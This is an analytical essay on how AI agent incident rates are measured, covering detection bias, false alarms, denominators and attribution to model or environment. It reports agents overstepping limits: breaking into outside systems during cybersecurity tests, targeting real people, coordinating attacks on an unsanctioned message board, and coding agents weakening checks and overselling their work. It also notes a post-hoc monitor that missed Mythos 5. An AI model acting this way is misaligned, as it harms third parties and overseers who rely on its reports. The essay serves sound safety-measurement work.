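# Attributing AI agents' incident rates to the system or to its deployment environment

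## What is an AI agent's incident rate, and what can change it?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps, such as running programs, searching the web, and sending messages. Its incident rate is the number of incidents it took part in, divided by the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Such rates are common in aviation and road safety, where people use them to compare aircraft or cars with very different amounts of use. The comparison is harder for AI agents because one agent may do easy tasks behind strict controls while another has open internet access and a task it cannot finish. Two disclosures from the summer of 2026 show this difficulty.

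Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, searched its records of 141,006 test runs and published the results on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six runs, Claude had reached the open internet and broken into the real systems of outside organisations, a rate of 0.0043%, or about one run in 23,500. Anthropic corrected the search in September, which raised the count to seven. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, published its *Incident Report*. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs (8.2%, or about one in twelve) an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

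AISI's rate is roughly 1,900 times Anthropic's, even though one model, Claude Mythos 5, was involved in both sets of incidents. Luck cannot explain the gap, because at Anthropic's rate AISI would have expected only one incident in thousands of runs. But the gap is also very weak evidence about Mythos 5, because the two rates do not measure the same tendency.

Anthropic and AISI counted different events. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude gained unauthorised access to somebody else's systems, so its six exclude any run in which Claude strayed onto the internet and tried to get into systems but failed. AISI counted any action on the live internet that went beyond the scope of the test, successful or not, and the most serious attempts failed. Applying Anthropic's rule would therefore reduce AISI's count of ten, perhaps to zero, while applying AISI's rule could only increase Anthropic's count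 of six.

The ratio also depends on how incidents are counted. Anthropic's six runs made up three incidents, since four of the runs hit the same company. AISI catalogued 19 separate actions in its ten runs but treated them as one incident. If we count incidents as each organisation grouped them, we get 3 in 141,006 against 1 in 122, and the ratio drops from 1,900 to about 390.

The tests also differed in internet access. Anthropic's tests were meant to have none, and Anthropic told the agents so, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside company whose test environment it was using, had left a connection open. AISI deliberately provided a connection so that agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. Anthropic's rate therefore depends heavily on how many of the 141,006 runs had internet access, a number its July post does not include.

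### The terms

The model is the trained network, for instance Mythos 5. The scaffold is the software that supplies the model's prompts, connects it to tools, keeps its memory and starts each new step. The model and scaffold together make up the system. "Agent" and "system" mean nearly the same thing, but "system" is more useful for distinguishing the agent from the environment it works in.

The deployment environment consists of the agent's tasks, access and permissions, safeguards, instructions and monitoring. A test counts as a deployment environment even if no customer sees it. The operator is the organisation or person that sets up and runs the agent. AISI was the operator of its 122 runs. In the runs that Anthropic disclosed, two organisations shared the role, and the open connection arose in a gap between their responsibilities.

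A run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to finish. Fortune (2026) described Anthropic's runs as test sessions in which a model gets a task inside a controlled environment while the tester logs its actions. According to Anthropic's September assessment of the incidents, the runs in which Claude broke into real systems each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

An incident, broadly defined, is an event in which an agent caused harm, nearly did, or acted beyond what it was authorised to do. Many definitions are narrower. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines incidents as events involving the use of AI agents that directly or indirectly cause harm. It also quotes the OECD, which uses "incident" only for events that led to listed kinds of harm and "hazard" for events that plausibly could have. AISI found no resulting real-world harm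 in its investigation, so under a strict harm definition its result might be 0 in 122.

An AI agent's incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have happened. Anthropic and AISI both reported exposure in runs, but hours or miles may work better for other purposes.

A disposition is a lasting tendency of a system to act in a certain way under given conditions. When Anthropic wrote in September that its models had shown "recklessness", meaning a propensity to keep trying to solve a task even when this could lead to harm, it was describing a disposition. An incident rate depends on the system's environment as well as its dispositions. A glass is equally fragile in a cupboard and on the edge of a table, but glasses on the edges of tables break more often.

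### What can move a rate

A little arithmetic shows how far a rate can move while the disposition stays put. Sort an operator's runs into kinds of situation. For each kind, let *w* be its share of all runs, *p* the chance that the agent causes an incident in such a run, and *d* the chance that somebody notices and records it. The rate we should expect to see on record is then

recorded rate = sum, over all kinds of situation, of *w* × *p* × *d*

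In a hypothetical example, an agent oversteps its limits in 10% of runs where the task looks unsolvable and the internet is open, and never in other runs. Those two conditions occur together in 0.05% of operator A's runs and 80% of operator B's. If both operators notice every incident, A records an incident rate of 0.005% and B records 8%, a 1,600-fold difference for the same agent. If A notices only half of its incidents and B still notices all of them, the difference doubles.

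The model and the scaffold affect *p*, as do access, safeguards and instructions. The *w*'s are the case mix, or the proportions of easy, hard, safe and risky tasks, and *d* is detection. Actual counts also vary around the expected count by chance. The two disclosures differ, or may differ, in nearly all of these factors.

| Source of difference | Anthropic: 6 in 141,006 | AISI: 10 in 122 |
|---|---|---|
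| Model | Claude models only; breaches by Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | Seven models; 17 of the 19 actions by Mythos 5, 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Scaffold | No detailed description in the post | No detailed description in the post |
| Case mix | A large collection of cybersecurity test runs | One challenge on two simulated networks |
| Access | Internet open by mistake | Internet open on purpose |
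| Safeguards | Misuse filters off in the runs with breaches | Misuse filters off |
| Instructions | "No internet access"; no limits on where to search | No instruction to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people |
| Detection | Search of old records | Security alert, then a review of all 122 runs |
| Chance | Six runs, four of them in one scenario | Ten runs, some of them linked |

There is good evidence that the model matters. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* reports a follow-up in which Anthropic restarted models from one point in the record of the AISI incident. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0 to 13% under similar conditions. Because the starting point was fixed, most of that gap presumably comes from the models, but it was measured at only one moment of one run.

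Scaffolds get less attention. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a programming agent that fails to correct a bug because its scaffold does not pass on all the error messages. The model may reason correctly from the messages it does receive. An agent could likewise overstep an operator's limit if the scaffold dropped the line that set it.

On case mix, AISI observed that its task was hard and that, in some runs, a faulty prompt made it look impossible to solve within the rules. It sees good reason to believe that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. This cannot be the whole explanation, since in some runs the agent overstepped even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended.

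The most suggestive evidence about access comes from another developer. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure that its own models, also in a test run with Irregular, had mistakenly received internet access and broken into a real website that shared its name with the fictional target. This closely resembles what happened in Anthropic's four runs against a single company. The similarity suggests that the environment contributed to the incidents, but doesn't establish it, because models from different developers may also share a disposition to act this way.

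A clearer prompt might lower one model's incident rate a good deal and leave another's unchanged. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. AISI edited the summary from which Mythos 5 resumed work to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

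Detection can determine whether any incidents are recorded. Anthropic's recorded count was zero until it began its review on 23 July, although the earliest incident it then found dated from April. The two affected organisations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran, and its discovery began with a general security alert about data leaving through an anonymity network.

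Chance can easily explain a small gap between incident rates, but it is unlikely to explain a factor of 1,900. If AISI repeated its 122 runs under the same conditions, and the runs were independent, the number with unsanctioned actions would usually fall between about 4 and 16. But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up, and later agents found and used what it had left. The plausible range is therefore wider, because one run's misconduct became part of the environment for later runs.

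### Who needs to know

A developer has to choose between retraining the model and re-engineering what surrounds it. In July Anthropic judged its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the test's technical set-up). That diagnosis favours engineering, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accordingly set out closer monitoring, hardened test environments and conditions for outside partners. By September the company had concluded that the models' behaviour was misaligned, which favours training, but it still believed that the incidents would not have occurred in a properly isolated environment. These conclusions are compatible, because if an incident requires both a reckless model and an open connection, removing either one prevents it. The choice of remedy then depends on cost and on what else each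 remedy would prevent.

An operator can usually change the model or its permissions more easily than it can retrain a model. AISI did both. Within an hour of the alert, it had stopped the runs and cut off internal access to the most capable models, and it has since worked on tighter network controls. Its list of publications for October 2026 includes an update on the security of its test environment and, three weeks later, a study of why Mythos 5 acted as it did. A smaller operator may have to choose one change. If overly broad permissions are the problem, a replacement model will have the same permissions.

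Regulators face the same choice on a larger scale, between rules for models and rules for the places where people run them. According to Kumari, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and a sibling model, Fable 5, in June 2026 on national security grounds, and Mythos 5 later became available again to a limited group of approved US organisations. Those measures restrict specific models and who may operate them, whereas a requirement that test laboratories isolate their networks would apply to every model.

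If the risk lies mainly in the system, an insurer can use the system's record with existing clients to estimate a new client's risk, but many clients may suffer losses at the same time because they use the same model. If the risk lies mainly in each client's permissions and monitoring, one client's history is a poor guide to another's, and it makes sense for the insurer to charge less for good controls.

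### Where the system ends

All of this assumes that we can separate the system from its environment, but where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and acknowledge that the boundary between system and context "can sometimes blur". Their example is a reward function, the rule that scores an agent's behaviour in training, which is part of the system but encodes a goal that comes from the task. They advise placing a factor in whichever category best helps to identify a remedy.

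Prompts are a common example of a factor that can belong to either the system or the environment. Ezell and colleagues list the system prompt, a standing text that the developer includes by default, among the system factors, which they describe as staying the same across contexts of use. In Anthropic's incidents, a system prompt falsely stated that there was no internet access. That prompt belonged to a particular exercise, so it was part of the environment despite its name. A sensible division counts the standing prompt that stays with an agent across jobs as part of its scaffold, and the instructions that an operator writes for a given job as part of the environment. Many prompts mix the two.

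Safety classifiers are harder to assign to either the system or its deployment environment, and more depends on them. These filters work in real time to block dangerous requests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. In the system card reporting on their testing, Anthropic (2026) calls Mythos 5 and Fable 5 "two configurations" of one model. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the only difference between their successors is that the Mythos version has more permissive safeguards.

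Anthropic found that Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Suppose Mythos 5 and Fable 5 went through the same badly sealed tests and Fable 5 had fewer breaches. If the classifiers count as part of the system, the two models are different systems in the same environment, and the whole difference is attributed to the system. The same data would attribute the whole difference to the environment if the classifiers count as a safeguard around a single system. An ordinary customer, who cannot remove the classifiers, has reason to treat them as part of the product, while AISI, which can switch them off as a trusted tester, has reason to treat them as a setting. Either choice is defensible, but anyone who attributes a difference in rates to "the system" has to state whether the system includes the classifiers.

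## Why do incident counts depend on who is looking?

An incident enters a record only if somebody notices it and then passes it on. Detection and reporting are separate steps, and an incident can drop out at either one. For a given system in a given environment, the number of incidents we should expect to find on record is

expected recorded incidents = exposure × true rate × detection probability × probability of being reported

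The true rate counts every incident, whether or not anyone learns of it. Detection probability is the chance that the operator notices a given incident. The last factor is the chance that a noticed incident reaches the record in question, such as an internal log, a developer's published report or a public database.

Suppose operators A and B each run the same agent 1,000,000 times under the same conditions, and each has 20 incidents. A detects 90% of them and B detects 15%, and both report everything they find, so A records 18 incidents and B records 3. Anyone who saw only the records would think A's agent was six times as dangerous. A significance test would reinforce this mistake. If A and B were equally likely to record an incident, a split of 21 incidents at least as lopsided as 18 to 3 would occur only about once in 700 comparisons. A careless reader who correctly ruled out chance would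 then blame the agent, although the difference comes from detection.

Selective reporting can reverse the order of the counts. If A published only one in nine of the incidents it found, its public count would be 2 against B's 3, and A, the more watchful operator, would look safer because it disclosed a smaller share of its incidents.

If we know the probability of detecting an incident, we can estimate the true count by dividing the detected count by that probability, so 18 ÷ 0.9 and 3 ÷ 0.15 both give 20. But measuring the probability requires a set of runs whose incidents are already known. METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI agents, found no public set of this kind for realistic agent work. METR's *MALT* (2025) was an attempt to supply one, with 10,919 labelled transcripts (written records of runs). A monitor's score on such a set applies to an operator's own runs only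 to the extent that the two sets of runs are similar.

### Searching the same records twice

Anthropic's incident count rose from three to four when it searched more transcripts. Its July count covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while assembling material for METR's planned independent investigation of the incidents, Anthropic noticed that it had missed a set of transcripts from tests that also turned out to have had internet access. That set contained the fourth incident, which occurred in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

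Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. A first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for a second stage to examine. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

The count therefore rose by a third, but the rate per transcript searched fell roughly 2,500-fold, from about one in 47,000 to one in 120 million. The runs were already over, so Claude's behaviour in them had not changed. Most of the fall comes from adding transcripts in which this sort of incident was unlikely or impossible, so it depends on which transcripts belong in the denominator.

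The wider search found all four known incidents again, but this gives limited reassurance that it didn't miss others. A search with only a 60% chance of catching each incident would still catch all four about one time in eight, and Anthropic knew about those four when it designed the search. The search would also have missed any incident that its first stage failed to flag, and milder incidents fell below the severity threshold.

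Detection can also depend on the agent. Anthropic tested several monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth and found its new live monitors reliable on this kind of behaviour. The classifiers that guard autonomous actions in some of its products would have blocked two of the three. A new set of monitors that review runs afterwards also caught two, but missed the incident involving Mythos 5, whose conduct worried Anthropic most. An operator that relied only on monitors reviewing runs afterwards would have recorded nothing against Mythos 5. When two models have different recorded rates under the same monitor, the model with the lower rate may just be harder to catch.

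### A catalogue of 44 agent incidents

Reporting affects collections that draw on several organisations at least as much. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and it believes most of the cases from public documents occurred in real use.

| Source | Incidents | How they reached the catalogue |
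|---|---|---|
| METR's own capability evaluations | 18 | METR picked the most interesting from a quick review of cheating attempts |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | 13 on Mythos Preview, 7 on Opus 4.7, 1 on Opus 4.6 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | Published individually by OpenAI |
| Companies that METR was assessing | 2 | Shared anonymously |

The catalogue lists 21 incidents for Anthropic and 3 for OpenAI, but these counts cannot rank the two developers because they also depend on exposure and on the probabilities that an incident is detected and reported. Anthropic's agents have a higher true incident rate only if the product of these three factors is less than seven times as large for Anthropic as for OpenAI. The catalogue contains no data from which to estimate that product for either developer.

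Developers probably differ widely in how much they report. METR included every incident that it found described in enough detail in public documents, so a developer that describes individual episodes in its system cards will supply more entries than one that publishes only averages. Mythos Preview alone accounts for 13 of Anthropic's 21 incidents. Google and Meta also took part in the assessment behind the catalogue, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but neither is among the public sources. Treating their absence as a count of zero would reward them for publishing nothing that METR could use.

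The 18 cases from METR's own tests were selected differently. METR had judged more than 100 solutions to be cheating, and the 18 reflect what its reviewers found interesting and had time to examine, so they cannot serve as the numerator of a rate either.

METR cautions that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. The same caution applies to its most reassuring result, that no agent in the 44 catalogued cases took effective steps to disable monitors or erase the evidence. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. This is true of those cases, but an incident in which an agent had erased the evidence would be among the least likely to be catalogued.

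### Public incident databases

Public databases depend on reports from people outside the organisations that run the systems. The best known, the AI Incident Database, held about 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Its editors count as an incident "an alleged harm or near harm event to people, property, or the environment" in which an AI system is implicated (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

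Even with a definition, editors have to decide where one incident ends and the next begins, so two databases could agree on every fact and still differ tenfold in their counts. Paeth and colleagues give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against many families. It could count as one incident or as one for each family, and nobody can say exactly when it started or ended. Repeated failures of a single product are similarly hard to count. The database's editors have proposed treating near-identical cases as "variants" of a known incident, but *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists how to count repeats as an open question.

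Some incidents are also more likely to be reported than others. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *incident timeline*, which classifies the database's entries, warns of sampling bias because reporting is voluntary. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that news coverage favours sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow and diffuse harms.

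Companies know most about their own incidents but have a reason to keep quiet about them. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a written account of harm may become evidence against the company in court. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share their records, but this has mostly not happened. Many companies do collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm". New laws may help only a little. Mengesha and colleagues note that California's law covers only a few leading developers and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control, and does not require the reports to be published. The European Union's rules are broader but do not require authorities to combine the reports or release them.

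### Testing a database against mandatory reports

For most AI systems, nobody can check how badly these biases distort incident counts, because no complete record exists. Self-driving cars in California are an exception. Companies testing them on public roads must report any collision within ten days and their mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, ICML 2026) used those reports to test the AI Incident Database.

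Abraham and colleagues borrowed their approach from epidemiology, where officials often have to act on incomplete case counts. They sorted each month into one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated", rather than estimating an exact rate. They assigned the phases using a rule based on the level and recent trend of the counts. They applied this rule separately to the database, which supplied 75 vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and to the mandatory collision reports.

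Over the 85 months that they compared, the two sets of phases agreed in 15.3%, or 13 months. Some agreement would occur by luck, and given how often each record produced each phase, luck alone would yield 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect agreement the two records cover:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) ≈ 0.062

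A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.062 is very poor. The monthly counts also matched poorly. The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the mandatory record had up to 22 collisions, and the correlation between the two counts was only 0.123. Allowing for a delay in news reports raised the correlation to 0.199 at best, which was still not statistically significant.

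The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the rule placed those months in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The mandatory record contained at least one collision every month and never entered that phase, so disagreement in those 46 months was inevitable. All 13 matches came from the other 39 months, where chance would have produced about 8. That is somewhat better than the kappa suggests, but hardly good enough to guide policy.

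The two records also differ in scope, since California's is meant to include every collision, while journalists pick the newsworthy ones. A news-based database might track serious crashes well even if its counts bear little relation to the monthly number of minor collisions. The study is therefore strong evidence against using news-based counts as a stand-in for all collisions, but much weaker evidence against using them for severe crashes.

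Abraham and colleagues think experts can do better by reading the reports with knowledge of how companies are using the technology. Without the mileage data, they identified the arrival of Waymo's cars in California, the later expansion of its competitor Cruise, and Cruise's withdrawal in 2023. This is a weak test, since they already knew the industry's history. They also describe these events as changes in deployment, not in the risk of each vehicle, so identifying them doesn't show which system is riskier.

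### Separating more harm from more use

Mengesha and colleagues try to separate changes in exposure from changes in harm per exposure. In their framework, the analyst first specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm, *H*, and exposure, *E*, for two periods, and calculates harm per exposure, *H* ÷ *E*, for each. The trajectory is "escalating" if exposure and harm per exposure both rise, and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. If the evidence is too thin, the analyst should decline to classify the trend.

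A worked case from Mengesha and colleagues shows how unstable raw counts are, though it concerns chatbots rather than agents. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when US users sought support. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. But some entries described whole populations of users or chatbots, so the estimated number of harms across the matching entries rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. In the OECD's database, matches rose from 8 to 77. Removing duplicates and composite stories left one individual case in 2024, counted as one harm, and three in 2025, counted as four harms. Depending on the database and the counting rule, the measured increase was fourfold, sixfold, nearly tenfold or more than 5,000-fold.

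They then used usage figures and company data to estimate that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, and harmful ones from about 2.4 million to 4 million. They classified the trend as "mitigating" because the harmful share fell from 60% to 33%, even though total harm grew by a factor of 1.7. Their uncertainty model gave that classification a weight of only 59%, with 32% on "unclassifiable" and 10% on "escalating".

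The fall in the harmful share rests on one developer's measurements of its own products. Mengesha and colleagues derived a share of undesirable responses from OpenAI's published figures, applied it to every company's chatbots, and multiplied it by exposure to estimate the number of harmful conversations. Dividing that estimate by exposure to separate harm from use therefore only gives back the share they started with.

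They also argue that trends are more trustworthy than single counts, because a stable bias cancels out. The recording identity supports this, since the ratio of recorded rates equals the ratio of true rates if detection and reporting probabilities are the same in both periods. That condition is doubtful for AI agents. Anthropic's search changed substantially between July and September, and a developer that has just had a serious incident is likely to search harder, so its recorded rate could rise even while its agents improve.

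### False alarms

The examples so far have assumed that every recorded incident is real. But automated monitors also flag some incident-free runs, and when incidents are rare, these false alarms can outnumber the real incidents. In the earlier example of 1,000,000 runs with 20 incidents, suppose a monitor has 90% sensitivity (it flags 90% of real incidents) and 99.9% specificity (it leaves 99.9% of incident-free runs unflagged).

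| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 20 runs with an incident | 18 | 2 |
| 999,980 runs without one | about 1,000 | about 998,980 |

Only 18 of about 1,018 alerts, fewer than one in fifty, are real. Treating alerts as incidents would overstate the true rate fifty-fold. Comparisons between agents would be distorted even more, because an agent with twice the true rate, 40 per million, would produce about 1,036 alerts, an increase of less than 2%.

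For half of the alerts to be real, specificity would have to reach about 99.998%. A second check is usually more practical. If an equally good reviewer examined the 1,018 alerts and made independent errors, about 16 real incidents and one false alarm would remain. But each stage loses some real incidents, and the errors are seldom fully independent, since a run that confuses one reviewer may well confuse another.

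False alarms make up a smaller share of alerts when the behaviour is common. If 2% of runs contained it, the same monitor would flag 18,000 real cases and 980 false ones, so about 95% of its alerts would be correct. A published alert rate is therefore hard to interpret without the monitor's error rates and some idea of how common the behaviour is.

### Monitoring rates for coding agents

Two published efforts to monitor coding agents produced very different rates. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and no real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare, more serious misalignment such as coherent scheming. Assuming a total of at least 20 million runs, the rate was at most about 50 moderate alerts per million. The rate of spontaneous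 misbehaviour must be lower, because many alerts came from deliberate internal tests.

As validation, OpenAI says its monitor flagged every case employees had separately reported, along with others they might have missed. This is an encouraging sign of the monitor's sensitivity, but employees probably report the most obvious cases, which are also the easiest for a monitor to catch. The comparison doesn't measure the false-alarm rate, although members of OpenAI's safety and security teams did review the moderate alerts.

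The higher figures come from an analysis of 8,600 coding-agent sessions, some from the researchers' own internal traffic and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a growing public collection of sessions from open-source developers. In the public sessions, the researchers found severe "monitor evasion" in 1.9% and severe "overselling" in 1.8%. Monitor evasion means the agent weakened a check on its work without the user's permission, and overselling means it gave the user a materially better picture of the work than the evidence in the transcript supported. Misconduct was severe if it was flagrant or had significant consequences.

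A language model judged the sessions against written criteria. The researchers revised those criteria after spot checks in a random sample of 100 runs and compared the model's verdicts with a small hand-labelled set. A second model, from a different developer, then argued against each severe finding, and the researchers reviewed the disagreements. These checks were aimed mainly at false alarms, which was the right priority because, at a rate near 2%, wrongly flagging even 1% of clean sessions would account for about half of the result. Missed cases were a lower priority. The researchers labelled a case severe only if the transcript alone could prove it, and they found misleading omissions hard to detect, so the true rates may well be higher.

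A rate of 1.9% is 19,000 per million, at least 380 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. This ratio doesn't measure how much better OpenAI's internal agents behave, because the two efforts used different definitions, severity thresholds and units of activity, and studied different developers doing different work. Almost half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit review rules that an agent could break. The researchers also warn against using the 8,600 sessions to rank models, because each model handled a different, non-random set of tasks.

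Relying on users to notice problems would introduce another bias. An analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions counted a breakdown only when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. That is a reasonable way to study what frustrates developers, but it misses any false claim of success that the developer believed. An agent whose false claims were more convincing would therefore have a lower recorded rate.

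## What should incidents be divided by, and how certain is the result?

An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, so even a complete and accurate list of incidents supplies only the numerator. Analysts can measure exposure in several units, each based on a different assumption about how risk builds up while an agent works.

| Unit of exposure | Assumption about risk | Agents it flatters |
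|---|---|---|
| Runs | Every run carries the same risk, however long it lasts | Agents with short runs |
| Actions, such as running a command | Every action is a fresh chance of an incident | Agents that split work into many small steps |
| Tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) | Risk grows with the amount of text processed | Wordy models |
| Hours of work | Risk accrues steadily over time | Slow agents |
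| Users | Each user brings about the same risk | Agents with many light users |
| Opportunities (runs in which the harmful act was possible) | Other runs carry no risk | Agents that create their own opportunities |

The choice of unit can reverse a ranking of agents by incident rate. In a hypothetical example, agents A and B complete the same number of runs, but B's runs last eight times as long.

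| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Length of each run | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| Total hours | 5,000 | 40,000 |
| Incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Incidents per 1,000 runs | 1 | 2 |
| Incidents per 1,000 hours | 2 | 0.5 |

A has half as many incidents per run as B, but four times as many per hour. If incidents occur at a constant rate of *h* per hour, the chance of at least one in a run of *t* hours is 1 − e^(−*ht*), or roughly *h* × *t* when that product is small. On this assumption B is safer, because a four-hour run by A would carry a risk of about 0.8%, compared with 0.2% for B.

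But the risk may be concentrated at the start of a run, when the agent first interprets its instructions. Suppose that 16 of B's 20 incidents happened in the first half hour. B's rate over that half hour would be 16 in 5,000 hours, or 3.2 per 1,000, which is higher than A's 2. Anyone comparing agents with runs of different lengths therefore needs to know when in the run each incident occurred. A customer with a fixed amount of work may prefer to count incidents per finished job. If A needs eight runs to do what B does in one, A will cause about 8 incidents per 1,000 jobs and B will cause 2.

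In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report on the breach found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join an unsanctioned message board that other agents had set up, where agents later coordinated the attack. This counts against treating all runs as equally risky, but it doesn't show that risk builds up steadily. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the main board began. One agent noticed that it could leave traces in a shared system. It posted its first message about seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, so if OpenAI had ended the run an hour earlier, the agent would not have posted the message.

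The same test shows why opportunities can be informative. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of those discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. A rate averaged over all 898 tasks would hide this difference, and it would fall sharply if OpenAI dropped the unsolved tasks, even though the models had not changed.

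Opportunities are hard to count, however. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30–40% of the target programs are impossible to break into in the intended way, well above OpenAI's 22%. An agent can also create its own opportunities. If an analyst divided break-ins by the number of runs with internet access, an agent that often escaped its isolated environment would add to that number, making its break-in rate look lower.

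### Santoro's argument about responsibility

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (April 2026), Santoro argued that each denominator also implies a different view of who is responsible for harm. His main example is health care, where he considers three possible denominators. The first is the model inference, which is any output an AI system generates, whether or not a clinician sees it. The second is the AI-assisted clinical decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The third and broadest is the patient encounter in which an AI system was active in any capacity.

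A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the numbers of encounters, decisions and outputs can differ greatly. A hospital with 20 harmed patients, 10,000 encounters, 40,000 AI-assisted decisions and 2,000,000 outputs would have a harm rate of 0.2% per encounter, 0.05% per decision or 0.001% per output.

Santoro does not say which party each denominator implicates. A rate per output probably implicates the developer, because it treats harm as a product defect. A rate per decision probably implicates the clinician who uses the tool, and a rate per encounter the hospital that chose to have it running. The association is weak, since someone who blames the developer can still calculate harm per encounter. But the choice of denominator affects who can lower the rate without preventing any harm. A developer could lower the rate per output by having its system generate more trivial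 outputs, and a hospital could lower the rate per encounter by switching the system on for routine visits.

The same problem arises with agents. A developer might prefer a rate per action, an operator's customers might prefer a rate per job, and a company whose staff approve each risky action might want a rate per approval. Santoro also warns that a well-measured rate doesn't establish cause. Even a reliable rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would have to be compared with the rate in unassisted care before anyone could blame the AI.

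### One incident or 700?

The numerator also needs a defined unit. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board in the Hugging Face breach, sending one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that earlier accounts had put the number of attackers at one or two. The revision would raise a count of attacking agents several hundred-fold without changing the number of breaches.

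METR says OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests but doesn't give an exact number. If we assume 30,000 for illustration, the same breach yields very different rates depending on what it is divided by.

| What the analyst counts | Numerator | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The breach as a whole | 1 | 30,000 runs | 0.003% |
| Every agent that attacked | 700 | 30,000 runs | 2.3% |
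| Attackers among agents that used the board | 700 | 1,200 agents | 58% |
| Attackers among agents on the board for at least four hours before the attack | at least 480 | 533 agents | over 90% |
| Failures of the test environment | 1 | 1 environment | no useful rate |

Each row measures something different. Hugging Face suffered one breach, and a count of one is appropriate for measuring how often outside companies are harmed. The last percentage measures how readily agents joined an attack once their peers had started it, but it is little evidence of how often agents start one. The 2.3% combines two steps, since about 4% of the assumed 30,000 agents used the board and 58% of those joined the attack.

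OpenAI attributes the breach to a combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their assigned goal. Calling the breach one failure of one environment has some merit, because the agents shared a way to communicate and many had tasks they could not complete. But the models' persistence came from training, so calling it an environment failure leaves out part of the system's contribution.

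Even a count of one depends on where the incident begins and ends. OpenAI treats a compromise of its own software service in late June as an earlier event, and it separates the agents' attacks on its internal infrastructure from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. Another organisation might count these as three incidents, or as one. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's public incident monitor, covers all three of Anthropic's incidents together.

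The attack rates of the two OpenAI models involved also can't be compared without knowing how many agents were launched on each. METR estimates that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model. If the research model also accounted for 95% of all agents launched, the two models had the same attack rate. If it accounted for half, its rate was about 19 times that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

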